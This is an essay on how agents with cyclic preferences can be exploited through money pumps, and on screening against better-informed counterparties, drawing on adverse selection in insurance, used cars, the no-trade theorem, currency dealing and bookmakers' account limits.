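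In a second kind of case, a trader makes an agent an endless series of offers, each of more money. The agent can stop after any offer and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Anyone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept each offer, and so to lose. Gustafsson replies that an agent that was going to accept every offer would foresee the penalty and refuse the first, so rationality cannot require it to accept them all. He tentatively suggests that the agent should walk away at once, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. So he does not object to walking away as such. This agent leaves because of what further trading would lead to, whereas the recruit in the Upfront Money Pump looks ahead and ends up paying.

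### Refusing to open negotiations

Before the first offer, the recruit could choose never to go to the dean's office. If staying away is free and final, this additional choice defeats the Upfront Money Pump, because the recruit compares keeping A at no charge with going in and paying $20, and stays at home.

Gustafsson does not discuss this defence, but his reply to agents who restrict their own future choices seems to carry over. He argues that such a restriction is an option added to the original problem, and that whoever adds it can also attach a cost high enough to make it unattractive. Suppose staying away costs the recruit $25, because they miss another appointment in the same building. They would go in and pay the dean $20. If staying away cost only $5, they would stay away and the dean would get nothing, but they would still be $5 worse off than a recruit with a consistent ranking,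 who could hear all the offers and lose nothing. The dean's first offer already works in a similar way to staying away at a cost, since the recruit pays $20 to end the dealing.

This inference shows only that refusing to negotiate would leave someone worse off in some possible situation, not that it usually does. That is enough to condemn the preferences only if Preferential Invulnerability is true. Most people can ignore a letter without losing anything, and according to a complaint Christensen reports, no clever bookmaker can force them to bet. Staying away must also be final, because a dean who telephones the next day is again the persistent exploiter, and a stranger could make the next offer instead.

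Gustafsson says he is not arguing that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. If his principles are right, a recruit who avoids every dean for life is still irrational. But if Separability is wrong, or if Rabinowicz is right that exploitability does not prove irrationality, cyclic preferences may be rational even in someone who pays the $20.

How an agent behaves depends heavily on how rare exploiters are and how much it costs to refuse trades. An agent that reliably refuses exploiters keeps its money even if its preferences are incoherent. An observer who sees that it never loses money this way therefore cannot infer that its preferences are coherent, because it may only be careful or lucky. The less its preferences cost it, the less practical reason it has to change them, which affects predictions about both people and AI systems. That cost depends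 partly on whether the agent can recognise an exploiter early enough, often from little more than the offer itself.

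## What an offer reveals about the person who makes it

People who offer a trade usually expect to gain from it. If they know more than the agent does, the offer itself is evidence about the goods, even before the agent has looked at them. Offers tend to come from those who gain most if the agent accepts, often at the agent's expense. Economists call this tendency adverse selection.

*Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) reports that insurers coined the term "adverse selection" for customers who use private knowledge of their own risks when deciding whether to buy insurance. Life insurance at the average price is a bargain for a man who knows he will die tomorrow, while a woman who expects to live unusually long finds the same policy expensive and doesn't buy it. An insurer that sets its price for the average person therefore ends up covering the worst risks.

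### A market that unravels

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that adverse selection can destroy a market even when every possible sale would benefit both sides. In its model of used cars, owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale.

To put his example in dollars, suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. A car worth $800 to its owner is worth $1,200 to a buyer, so a price of $1,000 would suit them both. But at any price, owners will sell only if their car is worth less than that to them. In the table below, each new price is the most that buyers would pay for the cars on offer at the previous price.

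| Price | Cars on offer (value to owner) | Average value to owner | Average value to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $0 to $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 | $0 to $1,500 | $750 | $1,125 |
| $1,125 | $0 to $1,125 | $563 | $844 |
| $844 | $0 to $844 | $422 | $633 |

Each time the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them. At any price p up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and only ¾p to a buyer, so buyers won't pay p and no cars are sold. If the owners knew no more than the buyers, every car could sell for between $1,000 and $1,500, and each sale would create $500 of value on average.

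If an owner is willing to sell a car for $1,000, the buyer can infer that it is worth less than $1,000 to the person who knows it best, even if the owner isn't lying about anything. Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had great difficulty buying medical insurance. As the price rises, the people who still want the policy are those most certain to need it.

Whether the market collapses depends on how much more the cars are worth to buyers than to their owners. If every car were worth two and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, the cars on offer at $1,000 would be worth $1,250 to buyers on average, so sales would go ahead. A merchant who can identify good cars and guarantee them can also restore some of the lost trade at a profit.

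### Why a willing opponent is bad news

In the used-car market, only the sellers have private information. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked what happens when everyone may have some. Their no-trade theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Before the information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that would help one of them without hurting another.
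- None of them likes risk for its own sake.
- They agree on how to interpret new evidence, even if they started with different opinions.
- When they agree to a trade, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts it. Each of them knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Each trader then learns something privately. By the theorem, if they all agree to a trade after this, none of them can expect to gain from it. If they all strictly dislike risk, they do not trade.

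The first assumption means that nobody still needs to trade to get goods they want or to insure themselves, so the only remaining motive is the hope of winning a bet. The other traders' willingness to take the opposite side is evidence to at least one trader that their own side is a bad one. The proof works by contradiction. If the traders could all gain from a bet in some situation, they could have agreed beforehand to make it whenever that situation arose. That agreement would have been a useful exchange they had not yet made, which contradicts the first assumption.

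We can retell Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example as a $1 bet between two grain traders. The first trader wins if the harvest is good and the second wins if it is poor. One of five possible crop reports is true, and each trader can only partly tell which.

| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a poor harvest | What the first trader can tell | What the second trader can tell |
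|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true report is 3. The first trader knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes the chance of a good harvest 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or two in three. The second trader knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes the chance of a poor harvest two in three. If neither reasons any further, both accept the bet.

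Thinking briefly about the other side doesn't stop them. The first trader can work out that the second would expect to win whether the report was 3 or 4, so the second trader's acceptance seems to reveal nothing. They have to follow the reasoning further:

1. The second trader would refuse the bet on report 1, because a poor harvest would then have only a one-in-five chance.
2. So if the first trader knows that the report is 1 or 2, and the second accepts, it must be 2. A poor harvest is then three times as likely as a good one, and the first trader should refuse.
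3. By the same reasoning, the second trader should refuse on knowing that the report is 4 or 5.
4. The first trader, who knows that the report is 3 or 4, can now see that the second would accept only if it is 3. The chances are then even.

Neither trader can expect to win anything, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will refuse. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

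The theorem assumes that traders reason through every step and are sure that the others do the same. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) criticises it for assuming that everyone can calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves out how prices form. Real people do bet against each other, and some win regularly. But the theorem still gives good reason to be wary of a bet unless you can explain why the other side is mistaken or what else they want from it.

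### Charging for bad counterparties

A dealer who posts prices for everyone cannot refuse the better-informed customers, because the dealer can't tell which ones they are. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows how such a dealer can stay in business by selling at one price, the ask, and buying at a lower price, the bid.

Suppose a dealer trades an asset that will turn out to be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal chance. A share m of the customers are insiders who know which it will be. They buy if it will be worth $100 and sell if it will be worth nothing. The other customers are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Competition keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero.

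Call the ask price a. The chance that the next customer is an insider who wants to buy is ½m, and the dealer then loses 100 − a. The chance that it is someone else who wants to buy is ½(1 − m), and the dealer then gains a − 50 on average. The dealer breaks even when

½m(100 − a) = ½(1 − m)(a − 50)

This gives an ask price of 50(1 + m), and the same reasoning gives a bid price of 50(1 − m). If a fifth of the customers are insiders, the prices are $60 and $40. Over many such assets, every 100 customers will include about 10 insiders and 40 other people who buy. The dealer loses $40 to each of these insiders and gains $10 on average from each of the others, so the $400 lost equals the $400 gained.

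Once somebody has bought the asset, the ask price is also the dealer's best estimate of its value. The purchase raises the chance that the asset is worth $100 from 50% to 60%, and the dealer's next ask is about $69 and next bid about $50.

A dealer can charge for the risk of better-informed counterparties instead of refusing to trade with them. Ordinary customers bear the cost by buying for $10 more or selling for $10 less than the asset is worth on public information. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) quotes an earlier statement of the idea by Bagehot (1971), who said that a dealer's gains from people who just need to trade must exceed the losses to people with information.

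This works only if ordinary customers accept the price. Glosten and Milgrom also consider customers who leave if the price is bad. Suppose the most that each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. The ask price then has to be 50 + 50m/(1 − m), which is $62.50 if a fifth of the customers are insiders. If half of them are, it reaches $100, and nobody gains by buying. A market that closes this way stays closed until the insiders leave or their information gets out some other way, because customers who don't trade reveal nothing.

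A dealer who keeps trading can also learn from informed customers. Roşu models an asset whose value keeps changing and finds that, in the long run, a larger share of informed traders does not widen the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices. The dealer is more likely to trade with an informed customer but also learns more from each order, and the two effects cancel out.

### From the goods to the trader

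Like the buyer of a used car, the recruit in the dean's office could try to infer what the other side knows from the offer. The recruit holds contract A, and the dean has offered C, the only contract the recruit would take in exchange. A dean who knew nothing about the recruit's preferences might just as easily have offered B, so the offer of C is twice as likely from a dean who has studied the recruit as from one who picks at random. Each further offer of the one contract the recruit would accept again doubles the odds that the dean has studied them.

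If the recruit initially believes that one dean in a hundred is an exploiter, three such offers raise the probability that this dean is one to about 7%, and seven raise it to about 56%. By the seventh, the recruit has completed the cycle of trades more than twice and paid $140.

In practice the evidence may be even weaker, because honest traders also try to offer people what they like. A bookseller who remembers a customer's taste will make offers that fit it well. If most honest deans ask around before making an offer, the recruit learns little from a good fit. The recruit would learn more from details that an honest trader has less reason to get right, such as a fee just below the most the recruit would pay.

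Insurers design some offers to attract particular customers. Siegelman repeats a rumour about an insurer that gave out application forms for elderly people's health insurance only at a third-floor office with no lift. Free health club membership would also attract healthy customers. An insurer may even know something about customers that they do not know themselves, such as the result of a medical examination or a credit score that predicts car accidents. People who accept these offers may still get a good deal, so an agent cannot assume that every tailored offer is an attempt to exploit it.

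As with used cars, the offers that reach the recruit are not a random sample, so the recruit should judge each one knowing that somebody chose to make it. This similarity is important, but the recruit's problem differs from the car buyer's in other ways.

The recruit already knows exactly what each contract pays and still has cyclic preferences, so a report on the contracts would not help them the way a mechanic's report would solve the car buyer's problem. The dean's offer is no evidence that C is worse than it looks. At most, it is evidence about what the dean will offer next, which helps only a recruit who looks ahead.

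The no-trade theorem doesn't protect the recruit either. It assumes that the traders have utility functions and have already made every exchange that would help them. The recruit's preferences can't be represented by a utility function. Whichever contract they hold, there is another they would pay the dean $20 to get, so there is always an exchange that both sides want.

This also defeats a popular test for suspicious offers, which is to ask what the other side gains. The test works well on a stranger who wants to bet on tomorrow's share price. But the dean's motive is obvious, and each swap looks like an ordinary trade that benefits both sides.

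The recruit could copy the dealer and insist on better terms from everyone. In the earlier example, each round of three swaps cost the dean $10 in time. If the recruit never paid more than $3 for a swap, the dean would collect at most $9 a round and would stop. But an exploiter with lower costs would carry on. To be safe from every exploiter, the recruit would have to refuse all fees, and so give up any improvement that costs money. The dealer's losses to insiders also shrink as the price moves towards the asset's true value, whereas each new round of swaps costs the recruit as much as the last.

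Some people use "adverse selection" for any situation where the options left to you are the ones others have passed over. An empty carriage on a crowded train may have broken air conditioning. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value, because everyone else bid less. On this view, an option is usually worse than it would seem if you ignored why it was available to you.

Critics object that this merges different failures. Nobody is selling the empty carriage, and the winner of an auction can overpay even if no other bidder knows more. They would keep the term for markets where one side has better information. The distinction matters when choosing a defence, because the passenger can look through the window before boarding and the bidder can bid less, but neither precaution would remove the recruit's preference cycle. The broader view is still a useful reminder to ask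 why an offer is available, as long as the agent doesn't assume that the answer is always the same.

### Why people go on trading

Most markets do not meet the conditions of the no-trade theorem, because people want different things and their needs change. An agent that refused every offer would therefore miss trades that would benefit it. A shopper buying milk has little reason to wonder what the grocer knows, since the grocer has plenty of milk and would rather have the money. Glosten and Milgrom's model also depends on such differences. Its ordinary customers trade because of events such as promotions, unemployment and illness. If everyone valued the asset in the same way, the dealer would have to set prices at which nobody traded.

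Adverse selection may also be less common than the theory implies, even in insurance, where the term originated. Siegelman argued in 2004 that courts and policymakers exaggerated the threat to insurance. If customers were using private knowledge against their insurers, those who bought more cover should have made larger claims than the insurers expected. Most of the studies he surveyed found no such effect, or found that something else largely offset it. The strongest exception was Alma Cohen's study of car insurance, in which drivers who chose a lower deductible cost the insurer $58 to $78 a year more in claims than those with the regular deductible, a difference of about 20%.

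He found that complete unravelling was rarer still. The best-documented case was at Harvard University, where a change in employer contributions made one health plan cost employees much more than the others. Younger and healthier employees left it, enrolment fell by about 75% in three years, and premiums rose nearly fivefold before Harvard withdrew it. But these employees were switching plans, and almost all of them stayed insured.

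Siegelman suggests several reasons why insurers survive. They ask questions and sort customers by risk, and they may use statistics to predict a customer's losses better than the customer can. Many customers hardly adjust their cover when their risk changes. Cautious people may also buy more insurance and have fewer losses, which is the reverse of adverse selection. In a study of insurance for long-term care, Amy Finkelstein and Kathleen McGarry found that customers had private knowledge of their risks and that the riskier ones bought more cover as a result. But cautious people also bought more and were less likely to need care, so the insured as a group were no more likely than average to need it.

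One court case shows how relaxed insurers can be. An insurance salesman named McAfee learned that his wife had incurable cancer. The couple then took out at least seventeen loans, each with insurance that would repay it if she died. The application forms did not ask about her health, and the court held that the couple had committed no fraud, except on two policies with McAfee's own employer. Siegelman concludes that such cheating must have been too rare for the insurers to bother adding a question about health.

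Twenty years later, Siegelman (2024), in *Risky Business*, gave selection more weight, calling it a crucial influence on insurance markets, though still not a universal one. Insurers often turn away people who want to buy, which is unusual for a seller. The economist Nathan Hendren applied insurers' own guidelines to people in a large health survey and found that nearly 20% would not qualify for life insurance and 30% would not qualify for long-term care insurance. Some kinds of insurance have failed altogether. A company called SafetyNet offered up to $9,000 to people who lost their jobs, and another product, WedLock, covered the costs of divorce. SafetyNet made customers wait six months before they could claim and WedLock made them wait four years, but customers could probably foresee a job loss or divorce even earlier than that.

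These failures weaken the 2004 argument, because a study of the policies people hold cannot include policies that nobody sells. Even so, most insurers stay in business while dealing every day with people who may know more than they do. An agent that refused to trade with anyone who might know more would give up many harmless trades.

The insurers' experience is less reassuring when the other party is an exploiter. Many insurance customers make little use of what they know, and most did not take out a policy to profit at the insurer's expense, whereas an exploiter has every reason to use whatever it has learned.

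## How to recognise an exploiter, and what mistakes cost

The recruit in the dean's office could look for five warning signs. Each of them misses some exploiters, and ordinary traders show them too.

| Warning sign | An exploiter who doesn't show it | An ordinary trader who does |
|---|---|---|
| Each offer is something you would take for what you now hold | A dean who reads out a fixed list of offers at the start | A shopkeeper who remembers your taste |
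| You are back with an earlier holding and have less money | A seller who stops before the circle closes | A dealer who sells your old car back to you after you change your mind |
| The trader makes small, cheap offers and watches what you accept | A trader who has learned your preferences from someone else | A shop that hands out samples |
| You can't see what the other side gains | The dean, who openly collects $20 a swap | A collector who keeps their reasons private |
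| The trader has a bad record | A swindler with a new name | An honest trader with a few unlucky customers |

The second sign is the hardest to explain away. Anyone who records their holdings and money can spot it without knowing anything about the trader, and it appears even when the seller means no harm. But it comes late, since the recruit is back with contract A only after paying $60. Even if they notice one swap earlier, while holding B, they do better to pay the last $20, take A back and leave for good.

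The same record helps in the Upfront Money Pump, because the recruit can see before paying the first $20 that they would end up with the same contract and less money. But people who renew a lease also pay to keep what they have, so paying to end up with the same thing isn't proof of exploitation.

Small test offers matter because an exploiter needs very few of them. Three questions are enough to reveal the recruit's circular preferences: A or B, B or C, and C or A. The exploiter could also ask these questions in a survey or a friendly chat, without making any offers.

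### When to act on a warning

Suppose that a share p of the offers an agent receives come from exploiters. A warning sign appears in a fraction a of exploiters' offers and a smaller fraction b of ordinary traders' offers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged offer comes from an exploiter is

q = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The agent should accept the flagged offer if (1 − q) times the usual gain from an ordinary trade is more than q times the usual loss to an exploiter. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, it should accept whenever q is below 25%.

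A fairly good warning sign might have a = 0.9 and b = 0.05. If 1% of offers come from exploiters, q is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%, so the agent should accept an offer that triggers the warning. If 10% come from exploiters, q is about 67% and the agent should refuse. The table shows the agent's total result over 10,000 offers.

| Share of offers from exploiters | Accept everything | Refuse flagged offers | Refuse everything |
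|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +9,600 | +9,375 | 0 |
| 10% | +6,000 | +8,250 | 0 |
| 30% | −2,000 | +5,750 | 0 |
| 80% | −22,000 | −500 | 0 |

In the first row, an agent that refuses flagged offers stops 90 exploiters but turns away 495 ordinary traders. These false alarms cost more than the exploiters would have taken. Flagged offers are worth accepting only while p is below about 1.8%, whereas unflagged offers are worth accepting while p is below 76%, because only one exploiter in ten goes unflagged.

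These limits depend on exploiters continuing to show the sign. If they learn to look ordinary, a falls to b, and q equals p whether or not the agent sees the sign. The limit is then 25% for all offers. If exploiters make 30% of offers, the agent would have to refuse everyone and give up 7,000 good trades.

The share p is a share of offers, and exploiters may make more offers than other traders. If 1% of traders are exploiters but each makes 20 offers for every one from an ordinary trader, about 17% of offers come from exploiters. An agent that considered only how rare exploiters are would wrongly ignore the warning.

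Whether to accept an offer also depends on how much an exploiter could take. An exploiter who can keep coming back might take 30 instead of 3. Flagged offers would then be worth accepting only if p was below about 0.2%, and unflagged ones only if it was below 24%. Limiting how often a trader may return therefore lets an agent be less selective about whom it trades with.

A second warning sign can settle a doubtful case. If it is as reliable as the first and independent of it, an offer that shows both has a 77% chance of coming from an exploiter, even when p is 1%. But the signs in the first table often have a common cause. A trader whose offers always suit what the agent holds is also the one most likely to lead it back to what it held at the start, so the second sign adds less evidence than it would if the two were independent.

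Few people know a, b or p for the traders they meet, but businesses with thousands of customers can estimate them. Some of these businesses screen heavily, mostly for customers who know more about the goods than they do. Such customers are a different danger from the dean, but screening for them involves the same trade-off between losses and false alarms.

### Bookmakers that limit winning customers

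A bookmaker sets odds for everyone and loses money to customers who can tell when the odds are wrong. Many bookmakers respond by cutting the amount such customers may bet. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), by the chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, gives figures from some of the largest online firms. Of 14.9 million active accounts in 2024, the firms had restricted 643,779 (4.31%) for commercial reasons.

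The firms had lowered the maximum stake on about 62% of the restricted accounts and closed about 52%, often after lowering the stake first. Of the accounts with a reduced stake, nearly 59% were limited to less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and 22% to no more than a hundredth.

The firms restrict winning accounts more often than losing ones. About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit over their lifetime, compared with 25% of all active accounts. These figures imply that the firms had restricted roughly 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss.

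Just over half of the restricted accounts were losing money, but some of these may have belonged to skilled bettors having a bad run. Unskilled bettors can also be ahead through luck. Bookmakers therefore look at whether a customer beats the closing odds, the last odds on offer before betting stops. Suppose a customer bets on a horse at odds that pay $3 of profit for each $1 staked, and by the time betting stops the odds pay only $2. The customer got better odds than later bettors could, whether or not the horse won. A customer who does this repeatedly is probably well informed.

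Regulators in Massachusetts checked whether firms choose whom to limit this way. A staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing odds were more likely to have their limits lowered, while those who didn't were more likely to have them raised. Firms had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but about 70% of those could bet less than a quarter of the default amount.

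The firms deny that they punish winning. "We're not banning customers for beating us," said Ken Fuchs of Caesars Sportsbook, who pointed to suspicious activity and broken terms of service, according to Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators*. Cory Fox of FanDuel told the regulators that firms limit people who try to profit from pricing errors or who place live bets from inside the stadium, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported. The customer in the stadium has knowledge of the game being bet on, while the one who hunts for pricing errors is closer to an exploiter, because the profit comes from a fault in the bookmaker's prices.

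The regulators' finding is a correlation, so it doesn't refute the firms' account of their motives. But it is also consistent with the firms preferring not to trade with people who are better at judging odds.

Bookmakers also seem slow to correct their mistakes. When the Massachusetts regulators compared the same accounts about six months later, most limits hadn't changed, even for customers whose record against the closing odds had changed substantially. A bettor who was limited because of early lucky wins may stay limited long after their results have worsened.

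Because bookmakers screen their customers, generous treatment from one is a warning sign. A firm that raises someone's limit probably expects that person to lose. The regulators found that customers with raised limits were far more likely to have VIP status, and CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* reported in October 2026 on the extravagant perks that firms offer people who are losing large sums.

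### How currency dealers grade their clients

Currency dealers quote buying and selling prices, and a client with newer information can trade before the dealer updates those prices. A dealer that trades directly with its clients can watch how the price moves after each client's trades. It can't do this on an anonymous exchange because it can't tell who is trading.

Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt (2023), in *Detecting Toxic Flow*, studied 462,023 trades between euros and dollars by six clients of one broker. They call a trade toxic if the client could reverse it at a profit within a set time. By this measure, 6.6% of the trades were toxic within one second, 25.5% within five seconds and 71% within 70 seconds.

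The clients didn't need great skill to produce the last figure, because prices fluctuate and nearly any trade will be in profit at some moment, given long enough. A long window identifies more informed trades, but it also raises b, the decision rule's term for the share of harmless trades that look dangerous.

The broker in their study can keep a trade on its own books or pass the risk on to the wider market. It earns half the gap between its buying and selling prices, and if the trade is toxic, the price then moves against it. Ignoring any risk from what the broker already holds, it should keep the trade when

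probability that the trade is toxic < half the gap ÷ size of the price move

The same rule applies here, with half the gap as the gain and the price move minus half the gap as the loss. On a typical trade of €2,000, the broker made about 16 cents if the trade was harmless and lost about 14 cents if it was toxic. With those figures, it should keep any trade with less than a 53% chance of being toxic. The limit was 25% for the agent that stood to lose three times its usual gain.

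Many firms judge clients by their trading record, which can be useful evidence but is a poor test by itself. Cartea and colleagues tested a running average of how often a client's past trades had been toxic, and found that it predicted the next toxic trade no better than chance. A neural network that combined the client's record and holdings with recent market conditions did much better, and its predictions got substantially worse without the information about the client.

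Some dealers sort clients into groups. *Market making by an FX dealer* (2021) found that a sample of HSBC's clients fell into two clear clusters by how strongly they reacted to price, and it works out separate quotes for each cluster.

Passing a trade on has an advantage over refusing it because the client still gets the trade. If the broker is wrong, it gives up about 16 cents and the client loses nothing.

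### Rejecting the trade after seeing it

Under a practice called last look, a currency dealer has a short time to reject a trade after the client accepts the quoted price. Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1000 and the market price then jumps to $1.1003. A fast client who has seen the jump buys at the old price, but a slow client who hasn't seen it may do the same by accident, and the dealer can't tell the two orders apart.

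*Foreign Exchange Markets with Last Look* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Walton, 2018) models dealers who reject any trade that would lose them more than a set amount. Competition keeps the dealers' expected profit at zero, so they pass on what they save by rejecting trades as a smaller gap between their buying and selling prices. Fast traders are worse off. Slow traders pay less on the trades that go through, but dealers reject the trades that would have been most profitable for slow traders, who may then have to trade later at a worse price.

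The test works better when prices keep moving in the same direction, because a fast trader's order then looks worse and worse for the dealer. When prices tend to bounce back, the dealer has more trouble identifying fast traders and has to charge everyone more.

A dealer that can wait before deciding may also be tempted to hold the order, see where the price goes and reject only the trades that turn out badly. The industry's Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC) has ruled this out, allowing checks on price and credit but no extra waiting, as *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look* reports. Britain's financial regulator takes the same view of deliberate delays, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator warns firms about certain last look practices*. By June 2026, GFXC (2026) counted 1,549 statements of commitment to its code of conduct.

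Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, describes an immediate decision as current practice. Unlike the simple decision rule, his model accounts for clients remembering rejections and sending less business afterwards, so each false alarm also loses the dealer some later trades. In his first example, which omits this effect, the dealer has no reason to reject anything if orders arrive within a tenth of a second. With longer delays, the dealer starts to reject trades and quotes tighter prices.

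### Brokers who set small investors apart

In American share trading, a dealer can select customers who are probably harmless instead of excluding dangerous ones. Many brokers send small investors' orders to wholesale dealers rather than to a public exchange. These investors seldom know anything the wholesaler doesn't, so the wholesaler can fill their orders at slightly better prices than those shown on the exchange and still make a profit. Some wholesalers pay brokers for these orders.

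Investors who get the better price gain from this, but the customers left on the exchange may lose. In the earlier dealer example, a fifth of the customers were insiders and the dealer sold at $60. If brokers sent half of the ordinary customers elsewhere, insiders would make up a third of those who remained, and the dealer would have to charge about $67. The remaining ordinary customers would pay more even though nobody had flagged or refused them.

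### Who pays for false alarms, and how people get round them

The decision rule includes the screening agent's loss from refusing an ordinary trader, but not the trader's own loss. If both sides would have gained 1 from the trade, including the trader's gain raises the limit for accepting flagged offers from 1.8% to about 3.6%. Between those two limits, a self-interested agent refuses people it would accept if it gave their gains the same weight as its own.

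The law mostly leaves the person refused to bear this loss. Rhodes notes that British firms have no duty to take anyone's bet, and that being a successful bettor isn't a protected characteristic in discrimination law. But under British policy, firms should be open about how, when and why they restrict accounts.

Massachusetts has gone further with a rule its regulators approved in February 2026. From June 1, firms must tell customers within 48 hours of limiting them and give a specific reason. Edelstein (2026) reports in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* that one firm suggested the phrase "due to a business decision", which a commissioner called "kind of offensive". Firms must also explain limits they imposed before the rule began.

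A specific reason for a limit helps an ordinary customer show that the firm has made a mistake, but it also tells a real exploiter which behaviour to avoid. The law firm Wiggin defends secrecy on other grounds in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, arguing that a bookmaker that has warned customers it may limit their accounts is simply running its business when it doesn't explain a limit.

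People who are refused often find another way to bet. Rhodes worries that restrictions lead customers to open several accounts, which undermines checks against crime, or push them to illegal bookmakers. The worry about illegal bookmakers has also come up in Massachusetts. Some refused bettors can go to exchanges, where customers bet against each other. Dorson (2025), in *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited*, reports that a consultant told the state's regulators the "best solution" would be to allow exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that welcome skilled bettors.

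Estimates of how many people a screen affects vary widely. In a survey of Racing Post readers, described in the newspaper's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, 31.8% said that a bookmaker had restricted them within the past year, over seven times the share of accounts in the official figures. Both figures could be right, because the newspaper's readers probably bet more seriously than most account holders, and one person may hold many accounts. A screen that turns away one account in 23 may therefore still affect a large share of serious bettors.

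Refused traders can also make things worse for customers elsewhere. In the last-look model, fast traders sometimes move to a market where dealers can't reject them. Dealers there have to charge more, so some slow traders move to the last-look market.

### Hiding one's preferences

An agent can also try to keep exploiters from learning its preferences. Currency dealers face this problem in practice. A dealer that holds too many euros lowers its prices slightly to attract buyers, and traders known as skew sniffers use the change to infer what the dealer needs to sell. *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* (2025) analyses how far the dealer should hide that need. A smaller price change reveals less, but the dealer then holds the unwanted euros for longer.

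The recruit could likewise say as little as possible about the three contracts. An exploiter would then struggle to tell who has circular preferences, and would have to try its offers on many people with coherent preferences for each victim it found.

Keeping quiet protects the recruit much less once the dean starts making offers, because every answer reveals a preference. Suppose the recruit holds A and the dean doesn't know the recruit's preferences. The dean offers B, which the recruit refuses, and then C, which the recruit pays $20 to get in exchange for A. Since the recruit has just given up A, the dean offers B next, and the recruit accepts. The recruit has now given up C, so the dean offers A, and the recruit accepts again. The recruit is back to holding A, and the dean has wasted only one offer. To be protected, the recruit has to limit the number of offers as well as keep quiet.

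Staying silent also doesn't protect the recruit from someone who will swap any contract for any other for $20. The recruit would make the full cycle of trades without guidance, as in Dougherty's story of the ice-cream seller.

An intermediary can hide who is trading. If one lawyer handled swaps for twenty recruits without naming them, the dean couldn't easily tell which recruit held which contract or tailor the next offer. But the lawyer would know every recruit's preferences and could exploit that information or sell it. A lawyer who relayed every offer a client liked also wouldn't stop the pump. Currency traders can get similar anonymity from anonymous order books, which the BIS contrasts with platforms where the two sides know each other. Anonymity also protects exploiters, so an agent that uses it gives up much of its ability to screen counterparties.

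Refusing offers at random conceals very little from an exploiter. If the recruit sometimes refuses contracts they want but never accepts ones they don't, a single acceptance still reveals what they prefer. Random refusals mainly waste the exploiter's time. In the earlier example, a round of three offers cost the dean $10, or about $3.33 an offer, and each accepted offer brought in $20. The recruit would have to refuse more than five out of six offers they liked before the dean stopped making money. They would also lose the same share of good offers from honest traders who asked only once.

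Leaving at random is a better deterrent if the exploiter owns the goods. Suppose the dean had to pay the first year's salary personally, and the recruit had a 10% chance of leaving for good after each swap. The dean would be $980 worse off if the recruit left with C, and $460 worse off if they left with B. A completed round would still earn the dean $60, but on average the dean would lose about $91. Even a 4% chance of leaving would roughly cancel the profit. However, the recruit would sometimes have to walk away from a swap they wanted, which brings back the objections to resolute choice. Leaving at random also wouldn't deter the dean in the original story, who doesn't pay the salaries.

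## When there are many counterparties

The defences so far treat the exploiter as one person, like the dean. People who defend cyclic preferences often do the same, and say that the victim would catch on after a round or two and stop talking to the exploiter. One reply is that a group of smart agents could take turns exploiting the victim for years, each taking so little money that the victim would have no reason to avoid any of them.

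### Three dealers and one cycle

Suppose an agent owns watch A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three dealers in three towns each stock one of these watches. The watches have the same wholesale price, and each dealer charges a $1 mark-up to swap its watch for the agent's.

| Trade | The agent now holds | Spent so far | When it last held this watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | $0 | Never before |
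| With the C dealer | C | $1 | Never before |
| With the B dealer | B | $2 | Never before |
| With the A dealer | A | $3 | At the start, with $3 more |

The agent loses $3 a round and $300 in 100 rounds, as it would if one exploiter made all the swaps. But each dealer needs to know only one of the agent's preferences. The C dealer, for example, needs to know only that the agent prefers C to A. No dealer needs to know about the cycle or the other dealers. They do have to restock, because after each round the C dealer has an A and no C, but an ordinary wholesaler can move the watches between them.

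An agent that screens the dealers one by one finds nothing wrong. The C dealer sells the agent a watch it wants, at a small and obvious profit, and treats other customers the same way. After 100 rounds, the agent's account with that dealer shows that it has traded an A and a dollar for a C 100 times, which is what a loyal customer's account would look like.

Limiting how often each trader may come back doesn't help much either. If the agent never deals with anyone more than six times, a single exploiter gets $6, but fifty dealers who each make six swaps get $300 in total.

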